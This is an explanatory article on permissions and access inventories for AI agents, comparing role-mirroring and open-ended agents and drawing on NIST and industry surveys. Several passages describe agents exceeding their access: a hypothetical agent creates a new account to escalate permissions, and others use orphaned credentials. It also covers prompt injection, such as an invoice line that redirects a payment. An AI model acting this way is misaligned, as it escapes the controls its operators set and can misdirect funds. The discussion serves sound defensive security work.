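# Permissions and access inventories for AI agents that have no human role to copy

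## What does it mean to give an AI agent access to systems?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. It might read a mailbox, query a database, restart a server or pay a supplier. Each action requires access to a system, and somebody in the organisation has to decide how much access to give. In computer security, deciding who may do what to which system is called access control. The field is several decades older than AI agents, but most of its vocabulary applies to them.

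An organisation deciding what access to give an AI agent usually starts from the access that an employee had in the same job. This works for a role-mirroring agent, which performs the known tasks of an existing human job. An open-ended agent receives a goal without predefined steps, and there is no employee whose access it could inherit. The mechanics of access are the same for both kinds of agent.

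### How an agent acts

A language model only produces output. If an agent has to find out whether a company has already paid an invoice, the model cannot connect to the accounting system itself, so a surrounding program, the runtime, does that. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations are available and what inputs they take, and the model decides when to call them.

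1. The runtime sends the model the task and a list of tools, with a description of each.
2. The model answers with a structured request, in effect "look up the payment for invoice 4417".
3. The runtime attaches a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system, and sends the request to the accounting system.
4. The accounting system checks the credential, determines whether its holder may look up payments, and returns either the record or a refusal.
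5. The runtime passes the reply back to the model, which proposes another call or finishes.

The model can choose an action without having access to the credential, and the accounting system receives the resulting request but not the task behind it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of the field, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the actor choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the runtime holding the credential and the service receiving the request may all be distinct. They therefore treat the model's output as an input to the access decision, not the decision itself. If an agent chooses to delete a file, for example, its output is only a request that still needs to be authorized.

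How much a single request can do depends on the tool. A payment look-up does one thing, but a command line accepts any instruction the machine will run, so one entry in the tool list can cover thousands of possible actions, including reading keys stored on the same machine. It also matters where the tool runs. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, command-line tools run in the deployer's application, whereas web search runs on Anthropic's infrastructure, where the deployer's network controls do not apply.

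### Identity, authorisation and permission

An identity is the name or account by which a system recognises a person or program. When a request arrives, authentication verifies that identity, and authorisation determines whether its holder may perform the requested action. The distinction goes back at least to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), whose glossary is still useful. It defines a "principal" as the holder of an authorisation and therefore the unit of accountability.

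An agent can present a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request, as Surapani and colleagues note, so checking the token does not replace checking the authority. Some credentials are also weak proof of identity. A static API key, a fixed secret string that a program presents to a service, works for whoever holds it, so the service cannot tell the intended agent from an intruder who has copied the key.

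A permission is the right to perform one kind of action on one system or set of data. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) points out that "read" is incomplete by itself, whereas an administrator can allow or refuse "read savings file". The natural way to write a permission is therefore as a pair, (action, system).

How finely to describe an action is a matter of judgement, and a bank example in the same paper shows why. A teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects an error need exactly the same read and write access to the same files. Their permissions look identical when both are described as (write, savings file), but the difference that matters to the bank is clear when they are described as (record deposit, savings file) and (correct entry, savings file). An organisation that lists its agent's permissions only as reads and writes will lose such distinctions.

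### The agent's own identity, or a user's rights

When an agent acts as itself, the organisation usually gives it a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Service accounts are common in corporate computing, but a conventional one is for a stable program that uses resources somebody chose beforehand, whereas an agent chooses its tools as it works.

Alternatively, the agent can act with rights that a user has delegated to it. The common standard for this is OAuth, which lets a user allow one piece of software to use another on the user's behalf without handing over a password. An authorisation server issues a token with scopes, which are short labels such as "files.read" for the kinds of access it permits. Scopes are coarse. Surapani and colleagues observe that "files.read" does not specify which documents the task concerns, who may receive their contents, or that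 the permission should lapse when the task is done.

Whether an agent acts under its own identity or with a user's delegated rights affects both safety and accountability. An agent with its own identity has the same access whoever is asking, so a junior employee might use an agent that can read the payroll to get salary figures that the payroll system would refuse to show them. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Delegated rights avoid it because the agent can do only what the user is permitted to do. But a senior administrator's permissions are very broad, and the logs may record the agent's actions under only the administrator's name. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for systems that distinguish agents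 from humans and also link each agent to the user it acts for. The draft asks for comments on how to do this, which suggests that the question is not yet settled.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside systems. A developer wraps a system, such as a ticket database, in a program called an MCP server. The agent's software gets the list of tools from the server and then calls them by name. In July, the project behind MCP reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

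The Model Context Protocol standardises how an agent makes requests to a server, but leaves most of the decision about access to whoever runs the server. The specification requires servers to implement access controls, but its authorisation procedure is optional. If a server communicates over the web and supports that procedure, the agent's software obtains a token on behalf of the resource's owner. A server that runs locally and exchanges messages directly with the agent's software should instead use whatever credentials the operator has made available in its environment.

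The list of tools can also vary with the permissions behind the request and change over time, so an agent may gain an ability without anyone changing the agent. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), a first draft of a standard, proposes a finer check that translates every tool call into a subject, an action, a resource and a context, and submits them to a separate policy service before the tool runs. The subject is the identity, and the action and resource amount to the pair described above.

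### Least privilege, and why organisations settled for roles

The standard answer to how much access a principal should have is the principle of least privilege, usually credited to Saltzer and Schroeder. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges necessary to complete the job. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, which can only do harm through privileges that the program holds. They added that having fewer privileged programs leaves fewer to examine when somebody suspects misuse. They treated a violation of their design principles as a warning of possible trouble rather than the breach of an absolute rule, and expected the designer to either account for the trouble or show that it was unimportant.

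Read strictly, the word "job" means the task in hand, so permissions should start and end with each task. Organisations mostly took it to mean a person's employment. Ferraiolo and Kuhn follow this second reading when they describe identifying the user's job, determining the minimum privileges it requires, and restricting the user to those. The result is role-based access control, in which administrators attach permissions to a role and then make people members of it. In a hospital, for example, the doctor role includes prescribing drugs, while the pharmacist role includes dispensing them but not prescribing them.

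Organisations set permissions by role rather than by task to reduce administrative work. In a firm of 500 people who each do ten distinct tasks a day, setting permissions by task would mean working out what each task needs, then issuing and withdrawing 5,000 sets of permissions daily. With roles, the administrator acts when a person joins, changes position or leaves. Ferraiolo and Kuhn argued that a role's contents change slowly once an organisation has defined them, and that roles were the only logical choice for employers with high staff turnover. A later NIST overview, *Role Based Access Control (RBAC)*, says the approach became the predominant model because it lowered the cost of administration. Role-based access control became a formal US standard in 2004.

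Role-based access gives employees more permissions than they need at any one time, because they hold all day every permission that any task in the role might call for. Most firms can live with this, since one person works at human speed, knows roughly what the job is, and answers to a manager. But the arrangement assumes that somebody can list the tasks that make up the role, and that issuing permissions task by task takes too much work. The first assumption doesn't hold for an open-ended agent, because nobody can list its tasks in advance. Whether software has now made the second out of date as well is a practical question without an obvious answer.

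### Granted, reachable, needed and used access

When people say that an agent "has access" to something, they can mean any of four sets of (action, system) pairs.

- **Granted access** is the permissions that someone has explicitly given the agent.
- **Reachable access** is everything the agent could in fact do, directly or through other systems, whether or not anyone meant to allow it.
- **Needed access** is the permissions that a given task requires.
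- **Used access** is the permissions the agent has exercised, as its logs show.

An imaginary agent posts a weekly sales summary to a team's chat channel. It runs its calculations on a report server, where a colleague once left a key to the customer mailing system. The database administrator gave the agent a standard role that also lets it delete records. The summary should subtract returned goods, but returns are recorded in a database that nobody thought to give the agent access to.

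| (Action, system) | Granted | Reachable | Needed | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (read, sales database) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (run script, report server) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (post, team chat) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (delete, sales database) | yes | yes | no | no |
| (read addresses, mailing system) | no | yes | no | yes |
| (read, returns database) | no | no | yes | no |

Granted, needed and used access each contain four pairs, but no two of the sets are the same, so a manager who only counted permissions would miss three problems. The agent can delete sales records, which its task does not require. It has read customers' addresses with a key that nobody gave it. Its summary is inaccurate because it lacks the returns data. Strict least privilege would make reachable access equal to the access needed for the task. Here the agent has access it does not need and lacks access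 it does, so an organisation that only removed permissions would leave the summary inaccurate.

The access an agent has used can differ from the access it needs. People are tempted to treat them as the same because logs are easier to get than an analysis of the task. In the mailing-system row, the agent used something it did not need. An agent can also need a permission that has sat idle for eleven months, for example to prepare the annual accounts.

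Reachable access is the hardest of the four to establish. Saltzer and Schroeder explained in 1975 that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could get at a certain file, one must check whether O'Hara has access to it, then may change the list of those who have access, then may change who can change that list, and so on. For an agent, one must also check what it could reach with keys it can find and through other programs it can start.

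### Two agents

The first of two examples is an invoice agent that takes over from an accounts-payable clerk. The clerk opened supplier invoices in a shared mailbox, compared them with purchase orders, entered them in the accounting system and initiated payment. The agent does the same under a service account. It needs only four permissions: (read, invoice mailbox), (read, purchasing system), (enter invoice, accounting system) and (initiate payment, accounting system). The pair (authorise payment, accounting system) is deliberately left out. The clerk never had it, because companies commonly guard against fraud by forbidding one person to both initiate and authorise a payment.

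The second is a cloud-cost agent whose only instruction is to find out why the company's spending on rented computing rose and to propose cuts. It starts under its own identity with permission to read billing data and monitoring logs. What else it needs depends on what it finds, so nobody can write its full list of permissions in advance.

*AI Agents* (Dern, 2025) describes a similar, hypothetical agent. Developers who like its suggestions also let it shut down idle machines, and by mistake they give it the power to change access policies. When the agent encounters a machine it isn't allowed to touch, it requests more permissions, creates a new account to use them, and leaves that account in place. The example comes from Oasis Security, a vendor, and Dern says such misconfigurations are more common than one might imagine but gives no figures. The example still illustrates O'Hara's problem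 in a modern cloud account, where a single pair, (change policy, access system), can let an agent obtain almost every other pair.

An administrator can compare the invoice agent's granted access with the clerk's old role and argue about the differences, but the cloud-cost agent has no such role for comparison. Booth and colleagues ask their readers, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable when the organisation deploys it.

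## How does an open-ended agent differ from one that takes over a human role?

When a company replaces an accounts-payable clerk with an AI agent, it has already made most of the decisions about access. The clerk could see the purchasing system but could not authorise payments, and the company can give the agent the same permissions. Nobody has made such decisions for an agent whose only instruction is to find out why cloud spending rose. How much of a disadvantage this is depends on how well the company chose the clerk's permissions.

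### The case for copying a role

The company knows which systems the invoice agent needs because the clerk used them every day. If the company forgets to grant access to one, invoices pile up and somebody notices within a day or two. A finance manager has also agreed that whoever does this job may enter invoices and initiate payments, and anyone who doubts that decision can ask the manager.

The clerk's role also came with a separation of duties. Like the clerk, the invoice agent starts out barred from authorising payments, and the company does not have to work out again which permissions are dangerous together.

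The company can also compare the agent's work with the clerk's past work. Suppose the accounting system's logs show that the clerk entered about 60 invoices a day from 300 regular suppliers, nearly all for less than $20,000. If the agent enters a $400,000 invoice from an unknown supplier, that invoice stands out. The clerk's hours and speed aren't useful for comparison, since an agent may work at three in the morning and finish a week's invoices in an hour. But the suppliers, amounts and account codes should be much the same whoever does the work.

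These advantages come from the job, so they would hold for any software that did it. The company could even run the invoice agent and the cloud-cost agent on the same general-purpose model.

### Permissions that the clerk never used

A role's permissions tend to grow, because people get extra ones to finish a project or run a report and nobody removes them afterwards. The *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, which Oso produced with Cyera, puts the resulting share of unused enterprise permissions at 96%. Both companies have a commercial interest in this figure, since Oso sells software that controls agents' permissions and Cyera sells data security.

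The analysis covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 per worker, over 90 days. It counted a permission as a combination of an action and a type of resource, such as viewing sales opportunities, so a worker who may view 500 opportunities and opens one has used that permission fully. In Oso's example of the method, a sales operations manager holds eight permissions, including deleting opportunities and sharing them with outsiders. In 90 days she views 15 opportunities and edits three, so she has used two of her eight permissions, or 25%. A separate count of records showed that workers touched 9% of the sensitive data they could reach.

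The headline figure is unclear because Oso and Cyera each apply it to both permissions and workers, without explaining how the two findings fit together. Oso reports that workers exercised 4% of the permissions they held, but also that only 4 in 100 workers took any action in most applications, and that those who did used 17% of their permissions. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) mostly uses 96% to describe permissions, as in its title, but its first finding is that 96 in 100 workers have an account in a typical application and never open it. If 4% of workers each used 17% of an average set of permissions, only about 0.7% of permissions would be in use (0.04 × 0.17), well below 4%. Both findings could be right if active workers hold far more permissions than inactive ones, or if a few busy applications account for most of the activity.

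The 17% figure is more useful for the invoice agent, because the clerk opened the accounting system every working day and people who never log in aren't a relevant comparison. Even at 17%, an agent that inherited a typical active worker's permissions would receive nearly six for every one the worker had used.

Some of the surplus is dangerous. According to Oso, 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data. More than 80% of access came from static profiles, which are bundles of permissions much like roles. In some environments, nearly 30% of users had administrative rights, compared with about 5% in many organisations. An agent given a copy of a human role would inherit these bundles.

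The study has limits, some of which Oso acknowledges. The companies in the sample already pay for tools to manage access. Graham Neray, Oso's chief executive, infers in the press release, *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), that the gap at an average company is almost certainly worse. That is plausible, but the data cannot show it. A 90-day window can also miss tasks the clerk does once a year. The study measured people rather than agents, so it does not test the press release's claim that agents will exercise every capability available to them. Oso's report labels its picture of an agent reading every record as illustrative.

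The figures do support a distinction between copying the job and copying the account. The clerk's job requires the four permissions that the invoice agent has. The clerk's account may also allow its holder to change a supplier's bank details or export the whole ledger, perhaps because a predecessor once covered for a colleague. A company that clones the account gives the agent those extra permissions too, which it would avoid by starting from the list of tasks.

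### Restraint that nobody wrote down

Surplus permissions did little harm while the clerk held them, because the clerk had reasons not to use them. The shared mailbox might contain letters about a legal dispute with a supplier, but the clerk had no time to read them and would have had to explain why if caught doing so. If a supplier's bank details changed overnight, the clerk would have phoned to check. The clerk also handled invoices one at a time, at 60 a day, so a mistake caught that evening would have affected at most 60 payments. An agent could repeat the same mistake 5,000 times in a morning.

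Copying the accounting system's table of permissions leaves out the clerk's habits, so the company has to turn them into explicit rules, such as a daily limit on payments and a requirement that a person confirm any change of bank details. It will probably miss a few, because people seldom describe the things they would never think of doing.

NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* gives a similar warning about broad access. An agent given a high-level instruction may try many routes to its goal and use tools or data that nobody expected, and it may, for example, delete a whole dataset. Even an agent with strictly limited permissions may gain more by finding and using orphaned credentials, which are working keys that no longer have an active owner. NIST based the post on public comments and conversations with industry, so it is informed opinion and doesn't measure how often agents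 behave this way.

Human restraint also fails. Companies separate initiating payments from authorising them because some clerks steal. An invoice agent has no personal need for money, but it may accept a forged invoice that an experienced clerk would have easily recognised. Permissions that suited the clerk's weaknesses may therefore not suit the agent's.

### Shared credentials and borrowed identities

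To copy a role, a company can give the agent a new account with the clerk's permissions, or let it log in through the clerk's own account or one that several programs share. The second option is quicker, but the logs then show that the account initiated a payment without showing whether a person or an agent was using it.

It can also undo the separation of duties. Suppose the company later automates the supervisor's job with another agent and runs both agents on one shared account. The accounting system would then let that account initiate and authorise the same payment, even though each agent has been told to do only half of the work. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, describes security guidance on a related danger, in which an attacker who compromises an agent with excessive permissions could approve payments or modify contracts while the audit logs look legitimate.

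NIST describes sharing credentials with agents as common, for both personal and corporate accounts. It is most concerned about financial transactions and health records, where an organisation may need non-repudiation (proof strong enough that nobody can later deny having made a transaction). Running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's user account causes the same difficulty. The agent can do anything the employee can, its commands look like the employee's, and its keys often sit in unprotected files. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying these to the identity of the person or system that operates it.

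In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online about their organisations' practices. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the results. The following figures concern the identity under which an agent usually acts.

| Identity | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity (one that belongs to a running program) | 52% |
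| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The figures add up to well over 100%, so respondents evidently gave more than one answer. They show which methods organisations use somewhere, but not what share of agents each method covers. They therefore don't support Baron's heading that most agents borrow an identity.

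Respondents were also asked what determines an agent's access. Predefined rules or automation logic was the most common answer (25%), followed by the permissions of the human making the request (23%). Only 18% named the agent's own permissions. Another 11% named a shared account, 4% said nobody had explicitly set limits, and 16% were unsure. Asked how often agents inherit access originally meant for a human or another system, 33% answered sometimes, 19% often, and 29% rarely or never. Some 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, although most of those agreed only somewhat.

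According to Baron's summary, 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish between the actions of agents and humans. In the detailed results, 32% could do so "very clearly", and the 68% is everyone else, presumably including some who could do so fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it. Attribution therefore seems patchy rather than absent in most of these organisations.

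The Cloud Security Alliance discloses that Aembit, which sells access management for agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. 18% of respondents reported no use of agents, so some answers may reflect expectations more than experience. The survey is reasonable evidence that borrowed identities and inherited access are common, but weak evidence for any exact percentage.

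A company can fix all of these problems by trimming the clerk's permissions, writing down the clerk's unwritten rules and giving the agent its own account. It can do so because it has a known job to check the result against.

### What the cloud-cost agent lacks

Suppose the cloud-cost agent finds from its billing data and monitoring logs that the bill rose by 30% in March. A developer may have forgotten to switch off a test cluster, the storage system may be making every backup twice, or the provider may have raised its prices. To check these explanations, the agent needs to look at the deployment system, the storage settings and the contract database. The company could list all three in advance, but it wanted an investigation because the cause may be something nobody thought of.

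Many companies already employ people to analyse cloud spending, but these analysts get much of their work done by asking colleagues. An analyst who sees a strange charge can write to the engineer who runs the cluster and have an explanation within the hour, without ever having permission to look at the cluster. The access system doesn't record those conversations as part of the analyst's role, so an agent given only the analyst's permissions would get stuck wherever the analyst would have sent a message. If the company instead gave the agent the permissions of everyone the analyst might have asked, the agent would hold a combination that no employee has ever held. The company can also let the agent send messages, but it then loses some of the speed that made an agent attractive.

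The agent also doesn't inherit a separation of duties. Its instruction covers finding causes and proposing cuts, but the company still has to decide whether the agent may carry out a cut and who would approve it. Developers who like an agent's suggestions can easily let it start acting on them, as in Dern's hypothetical example, without anyone treating this as a new decision.

Past activity doesn't help much either. A company has good reason to be suspicious when the invoice agent opens a system for the first time, but when the cloud-cost agent does so, it may be doing exactly what it was deployed to do. After a few months there will be logs of its earlier investigations, but the next cause may lie in a different system, so an alarm that goes off at every new system would go off during most successful investigations.

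One advantage of having no template is that the cloud-cost agent need not inherit an old account with years of surplus permissions. The company can begin with two permissions and grant each further one deliberately. This advantage disappears if the company instead gives the agent the permissions of whoever starts it, as 23% of Baron's respondents reported doing for agents in general. An agent started by a cloud administrator would then have all of the administrator's access for an investigation that may only require reading three systems.

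### No fixed program to derive permissions from

Administrators have traditionally based permissions on human roles, but for ordinary software they can also look at the program itself. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses Android, the phone operating system, as an example. A developer writes an app for a fixed set of tasks, chooses the permissions it needs from a list and presents them to the user at installation. If a torch app requests access to the address book, anyone can analyse its code to check whether any of its functions require it.

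An AI agent has no equivalent code, because its runtime mostly passes requests between the model and the tools. The model works out the steps from a description in everyday language, and may choose different steps next time. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the agent as, in effect, synthesising many programs on the fly. An analyst can learn from the runtime's code which tools the agent can call, but not which ones a particular task will require.

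They illustrate this with a browser agent whose user asks it to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a website where programmers track their work. Under least privilege, the agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but may do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request.

When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change. One option is to erase the agent's working memory and derive a new policy from the new request alone. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. The other option is to extend the existing policy, but the agent's memory still contains text from the web, and an attacker may have written some of it to influence the extension. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this as a research problem, but suggest policy languages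 precise enough for formal reasoning, so that software can work out how each new policy changes the agent's overall privileges.

The GitLab request is an easy case because it names both the system and the issue. The cloud-cost agent's task, "Find out why spending rose", names neither, so even its full text is not enough to derive the permissions. What the agent needs at step ten depends on what it finds at step nine. Christodorescu and colleagues recognise that tasks are often underspecified in this way, which is one reason they consider policies difficult to predict.

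Strictly speaking, the argument also applies to the invoice agent, since its model is just as general and it has no more code to analyse than an open-ended agent. But the clerk's job can be used instead of code, because it supplies a list of operations to compare with the agent's permissions, line by line.

A company can still limit an open-ended agent in advance, even though the access the agent needs depends on the task. The access it can reach depends largely on its tools, credentials and network connections, which exist before the task does. For example, a company may be unable to predict whether the cloud-cost agent will need the storage settings, but it can make sure the agent never holds credentials for the payroll system.

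### NIST's question and its answers so far

In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions might not be fully predictable. The cloud-cost agent presents this problem. In the same draft, they also asked how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user has the right to see the combined answer, which makes the problem harder. For example, billing data and the names of software projects may each be harmless, but a report that combines them could reveal how much the company is spending on an unannounced product.

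The draft drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that runs the project, has released a summary of the responses and accepts further comments on a rolling basis. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, covers the same agents as the draft but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". Biometric Update attributes the change to a September 2026 executive order that prescribes the term for federal agencies.

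NIST's August post mainly warns against old mistakes, such as issuing credentials that never expire and relying too much on human approval, which people soon give without reading the request. It recommends limiting broad access by matching permissions to the business value of the agent's work and the organisation's tolerance for risk. It also points to standards that allow finer permissions. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, let software request permission for a single payment to one supplier, where an ordinary scope might cover all payments. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, are meant to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of agents and services, so that each passes on no more authority than it received.

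These standards would let the company write down a narrow permission for the cloud-cost agent, but they do not help the company work out in advance which narrow permission the agent will need.

In October 2026 NIST published ten tenets in a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, an organisation should treat each agent as an accountable identity and be able to trace it to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a human should step in when the stakes rise. The organisation should also keep what the agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try.

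Making permissions temporary comes closest to answering the February question. If permissions expire quickly and the organisation can issue new ones as the work proceeds, it doesn't have to predict everything the agent will need before it starts. It must instead make a sound decision on each request, which may be easier. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. The NCCoE plans to test them in demonstrations and publish a practice guide with example systems, so for now the tenets are design goals without published results.

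### The confused deputy problem

Even a perfectly chosen set of permissions leaves a problem that affects the two kinds of agent unequally. Norm Hardy named it in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. A company let its customers use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory contained the company's billing records. Customers could choose a file name for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer entered the name of the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

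The compiler needed its access to the directory for a legitimate purpose, and nobody had stolen a password. It acted for the company when it wrote statistics and for the customer when it wrote debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system whose authority a particular request relied on. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority gets to misuse its own authority.

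The payroll example in the previous section has the same structure, and delegated rights solve it, but they do not solve cases where the instructions come from a third party. Language models can mistake text in a document for an instruction, and attackers exploit this by planting instructions where an agent will read them, which is called prompt injection. For example, a dishonest supplier could tell the agent, in a line added to an invoice, to send the payment to a different bank account. The supplier has no access to the accounting system, but the agent does, and it could make the payment even if its permissions were set correctly.

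The company can set a fairly firm limit on how an invoice affects what the invoice agent does. An invoice supplies amounts, dates and a supplier's name, but it should never change which tools the agent uses or where the money goes. The company can enforce this in the runtime or the accounting system, for example by accepting bank details only from the supplier register.

The cloud-cost agent is supposed to change direction based on what it reads. If it reads in a log that the cluster's settings have moved to another system, it should look there. But an instruction in the log to copy an access key to that system may be an attack. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss a benign case of redirection, in which an agent summarising one GitLab issue finds that it depends on another and reads that one as well. They distinguish welcome from unwelcome redirection by where the text came from and how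 far it changes the task, but add that current agents have little reliable information about the source of an instruction.

Training the model to refuse suspicious instructions reduces the danger, but Christodorescu and colleagues object to relying on it. If a check is right 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the other 1%. NIST therefore wants access decisions to be deterministic, meaning that software outside the model applies fixed rules and gives the same answer to the same request. According to Biometric Update, NIST would combine such decisions with delegation, least privilege and a separation between policy and the agent's reasoning, and doesn't expect any one of these measures to stop a confused deputy by itself.

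### The two kinds of agent compared

| | Role-mirroring agent (invoices) | Open-ended agent (cloud costs) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems needed | Known from the clerk's work | Emerge during the investigation |
| Starting permissions | The clerk's tasks, after removing surplus access | A small set chosen for the first steps |
| Separation of duties | Inherited, if each agent has its own account | The company must design it |
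| Sign of trouble | Departure from past activity | Hard to tell from normal exploration |
| Text the agent reads | Supplies data for fixed steps | May properly change the next step |
| Likely error in granting access | Copying permissions nobody used | Borrowing a powerful user's permissions |

Many agents fall between these two. In Baron's survey, 67% of organisations used agents to automate tasks, 52% to retrieve data or do research, 50% to help developers and 41% to run infrastructure. An agent in any of these categories may follow a known procedure for only some of its work. A help-desk agent copies a human job when it resets passwords, but it has to investigate when an employee tells it that "the laptop is slow".

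The invoice agent would become more open-ended if the finance manager added "and sort out any discrepancies". A missing delivery note might lead it to the warehouse system, where the clerk would have phoned the warehouse, and a disputed price might lead it to the contracts. It therefore makes more sense to classify each of the agent's tasks than the agent as a whole. The company can keep the clerk's permissions for matching and entering invoices, treat investigating discrepancies as open-ended work, and decide separately what access that work needs.

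## How can an organisation list every system the agent can reach?

Before the cloud-cost agent starts its first task, the company can work out what the agent could reach with its credentials, tools and network connections. It records the result in an access inventory, which lists each agent's owner, credentials, tools, permissions and reachable systems. The invoice agent needs an inventory too, because the clerk's role only shows what that agent should be able to do.

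The organisation first has to find its agents. It then lists each agent's credentials and everything else the agent can use, follows every connection from there until it finds no new systems, and records what the agent could do in each system.

### Finding the agents and their owners

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, in the past year 82% of organisations discovered at least one AI agent or workflow that their security or IT staff had not known about. Help Net Security's *The hidden risk of non-human identities in AI adoption* (2026) describes a survey by Delinea, a security supplier, in which 53% of organisations said they regularly encounter unauthorised AI tools and agents in their systems. Some 82% are confident they can discover non-human identities (accounts that belong to programs) with access to production systems,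 but fewer than one in three check in real time what those identities and agents do.

These figures don't show how many agents a typical company has missed. A company that searches thoroughly will find more unknown agents than one that hardly looks.

Companies have traditionally found unapproved software by watching network traffic for connections to unfamiliar addresses. The tianpan.co blog post *Shadow Agents* (2026) argues that this fails when a developer adds an agent to an approved service, because the agent's calls look like the service's normal traffic. The addition may be only three lines long, and code reviewers, who are looking for bugs and security holes, may not notice that it lets the program choose its own actions. The post offers no measurements, but its reasoning is sound, so the company has to search for other traces.

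Where to search depends on who runs the agent. The Hacker News' *Who Approved This Agent?* (2026) distinguishes personal agents, which work for one employee with that employee's permissions, from third-party agents, which vendors build into their products. The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Becoming Privilege Escalation Paths* (2026) describes shared agents that serve many users across an organisation.

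| Kind of agent | Where to search | Suitable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Configuration files on employees' computers; OAuth approvals that employees have given | The employee |
| Third-party | Administrator settings of software the company already buys | Whoever is responsible for the contract |
| Shared | Code repositories, agent-building tools, service accounts, bills from model providers | The manager of the team that runs it |

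The owner should be a named person who can explain what the agent is for and has the authority to switch it off. A team mailing list is a poor substitute because teams merge and people leave while the agent keeps its access. If nobody will accept responsibility for an agent, the company has good reason to suspend its credentials after checking what depends on them.

Okta, which sells identity software, recommends in *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* (2026) that companies register every agent before deploying it. A company that controls the credentials can then refuse to issue any to an unregistered agent. But an employee can still give an agent a key that the employee already has, so the company also has to search for unregistered agents from time to time.

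### Asking the issuing system what each credential permits

The company next lists every credential the agent's runtime holds. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, head of the security supplier Orchid, describes an agent that sets up new employees. It connects to the HR system, an identity provider, ticketing, payroll and internal applications. Each connection uses an OAuth token, an API key, a service account or an account borrowed from a person. The company may have approved the agent and the software used to build it without reviewing those accounts.

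A credential's name shows only what someone once intended it to allow. A key labelled "billing-read-only" may belong to an account that an administrator has since added to a more powerful group. The company should query the system that issued the credential for its current permissions. A database can list an account's rights, including those inherited from groups. A cloud provider's access service can show which policies apply to an identity, and an authorisation server can usually report a token's scopes. If the result is vague, as with the scope "files.read", the company can test the credential with harmless requests, such as listing the folders it can open.

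It also matters whether the holder can change permissions or create new credentials. This was the problem with O'Hara's file in 1975. If the agent can give itself a permission, the inventory should list that permission as reachable, even if the agent doesn't hold it today.

The company should also record who can give the agent tasks. As in the payroll example, these people may be able to use the agent to see data that their own permissions don't cover. An inventory that lists only the agent's permissions would not show who they are.

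### Listing everything else the agent can use

An agent can also act through its tools, the machine it runs on, its network connections, its memory and any other agents it can start.

The runtime and its MCP servers can list the agent's tools. The company should record each tool's name, what it does and who maintains it. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, so an agent may well use tools that nobody in the company wrote.

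A command line needs a closer look than other tools. An agent that can run commands bypasses controls that the company has placed on its tools and network gateway, according to the *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*, part of the *AI Governance Framework* (2026) from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry. Even a command that seems harmless can do more than expected. For example, `find`, a standard command for locating files, can also start another program for each file it finds. FINOS points to public catalogues of such commands, which a company can compare with the programs installed on the agent's machine.

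For the machine the agent runs on, the company lists the files and disks the agent's processes can read, the values in environment variables (settings that programs inherit when they start, often including keys), and any identity the machine has. A rented cloud machine often has its own identity, which programs running on it can use without a password.

An organisation can find the network routes by trying to connect to internal systems and outside addresses from inside the agent's environment. It should separately record tools that run on a supplier's infrastructure, such as web search, because this test won't reveal them.

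The inventory needs an entry for the agent's memory because the agent can use what it saved during one task in later tasks. If it saved a list of customers in March, it can still read that list in June, even if the company withdrew its access to the customer database in April.

Surapani and colleagues point out that sub-agents, which the main agent starts to do part of its work, may have their own hidden instructions, memories and credentials. Each sub-agent should have its own record, linked from the agent that can start it.

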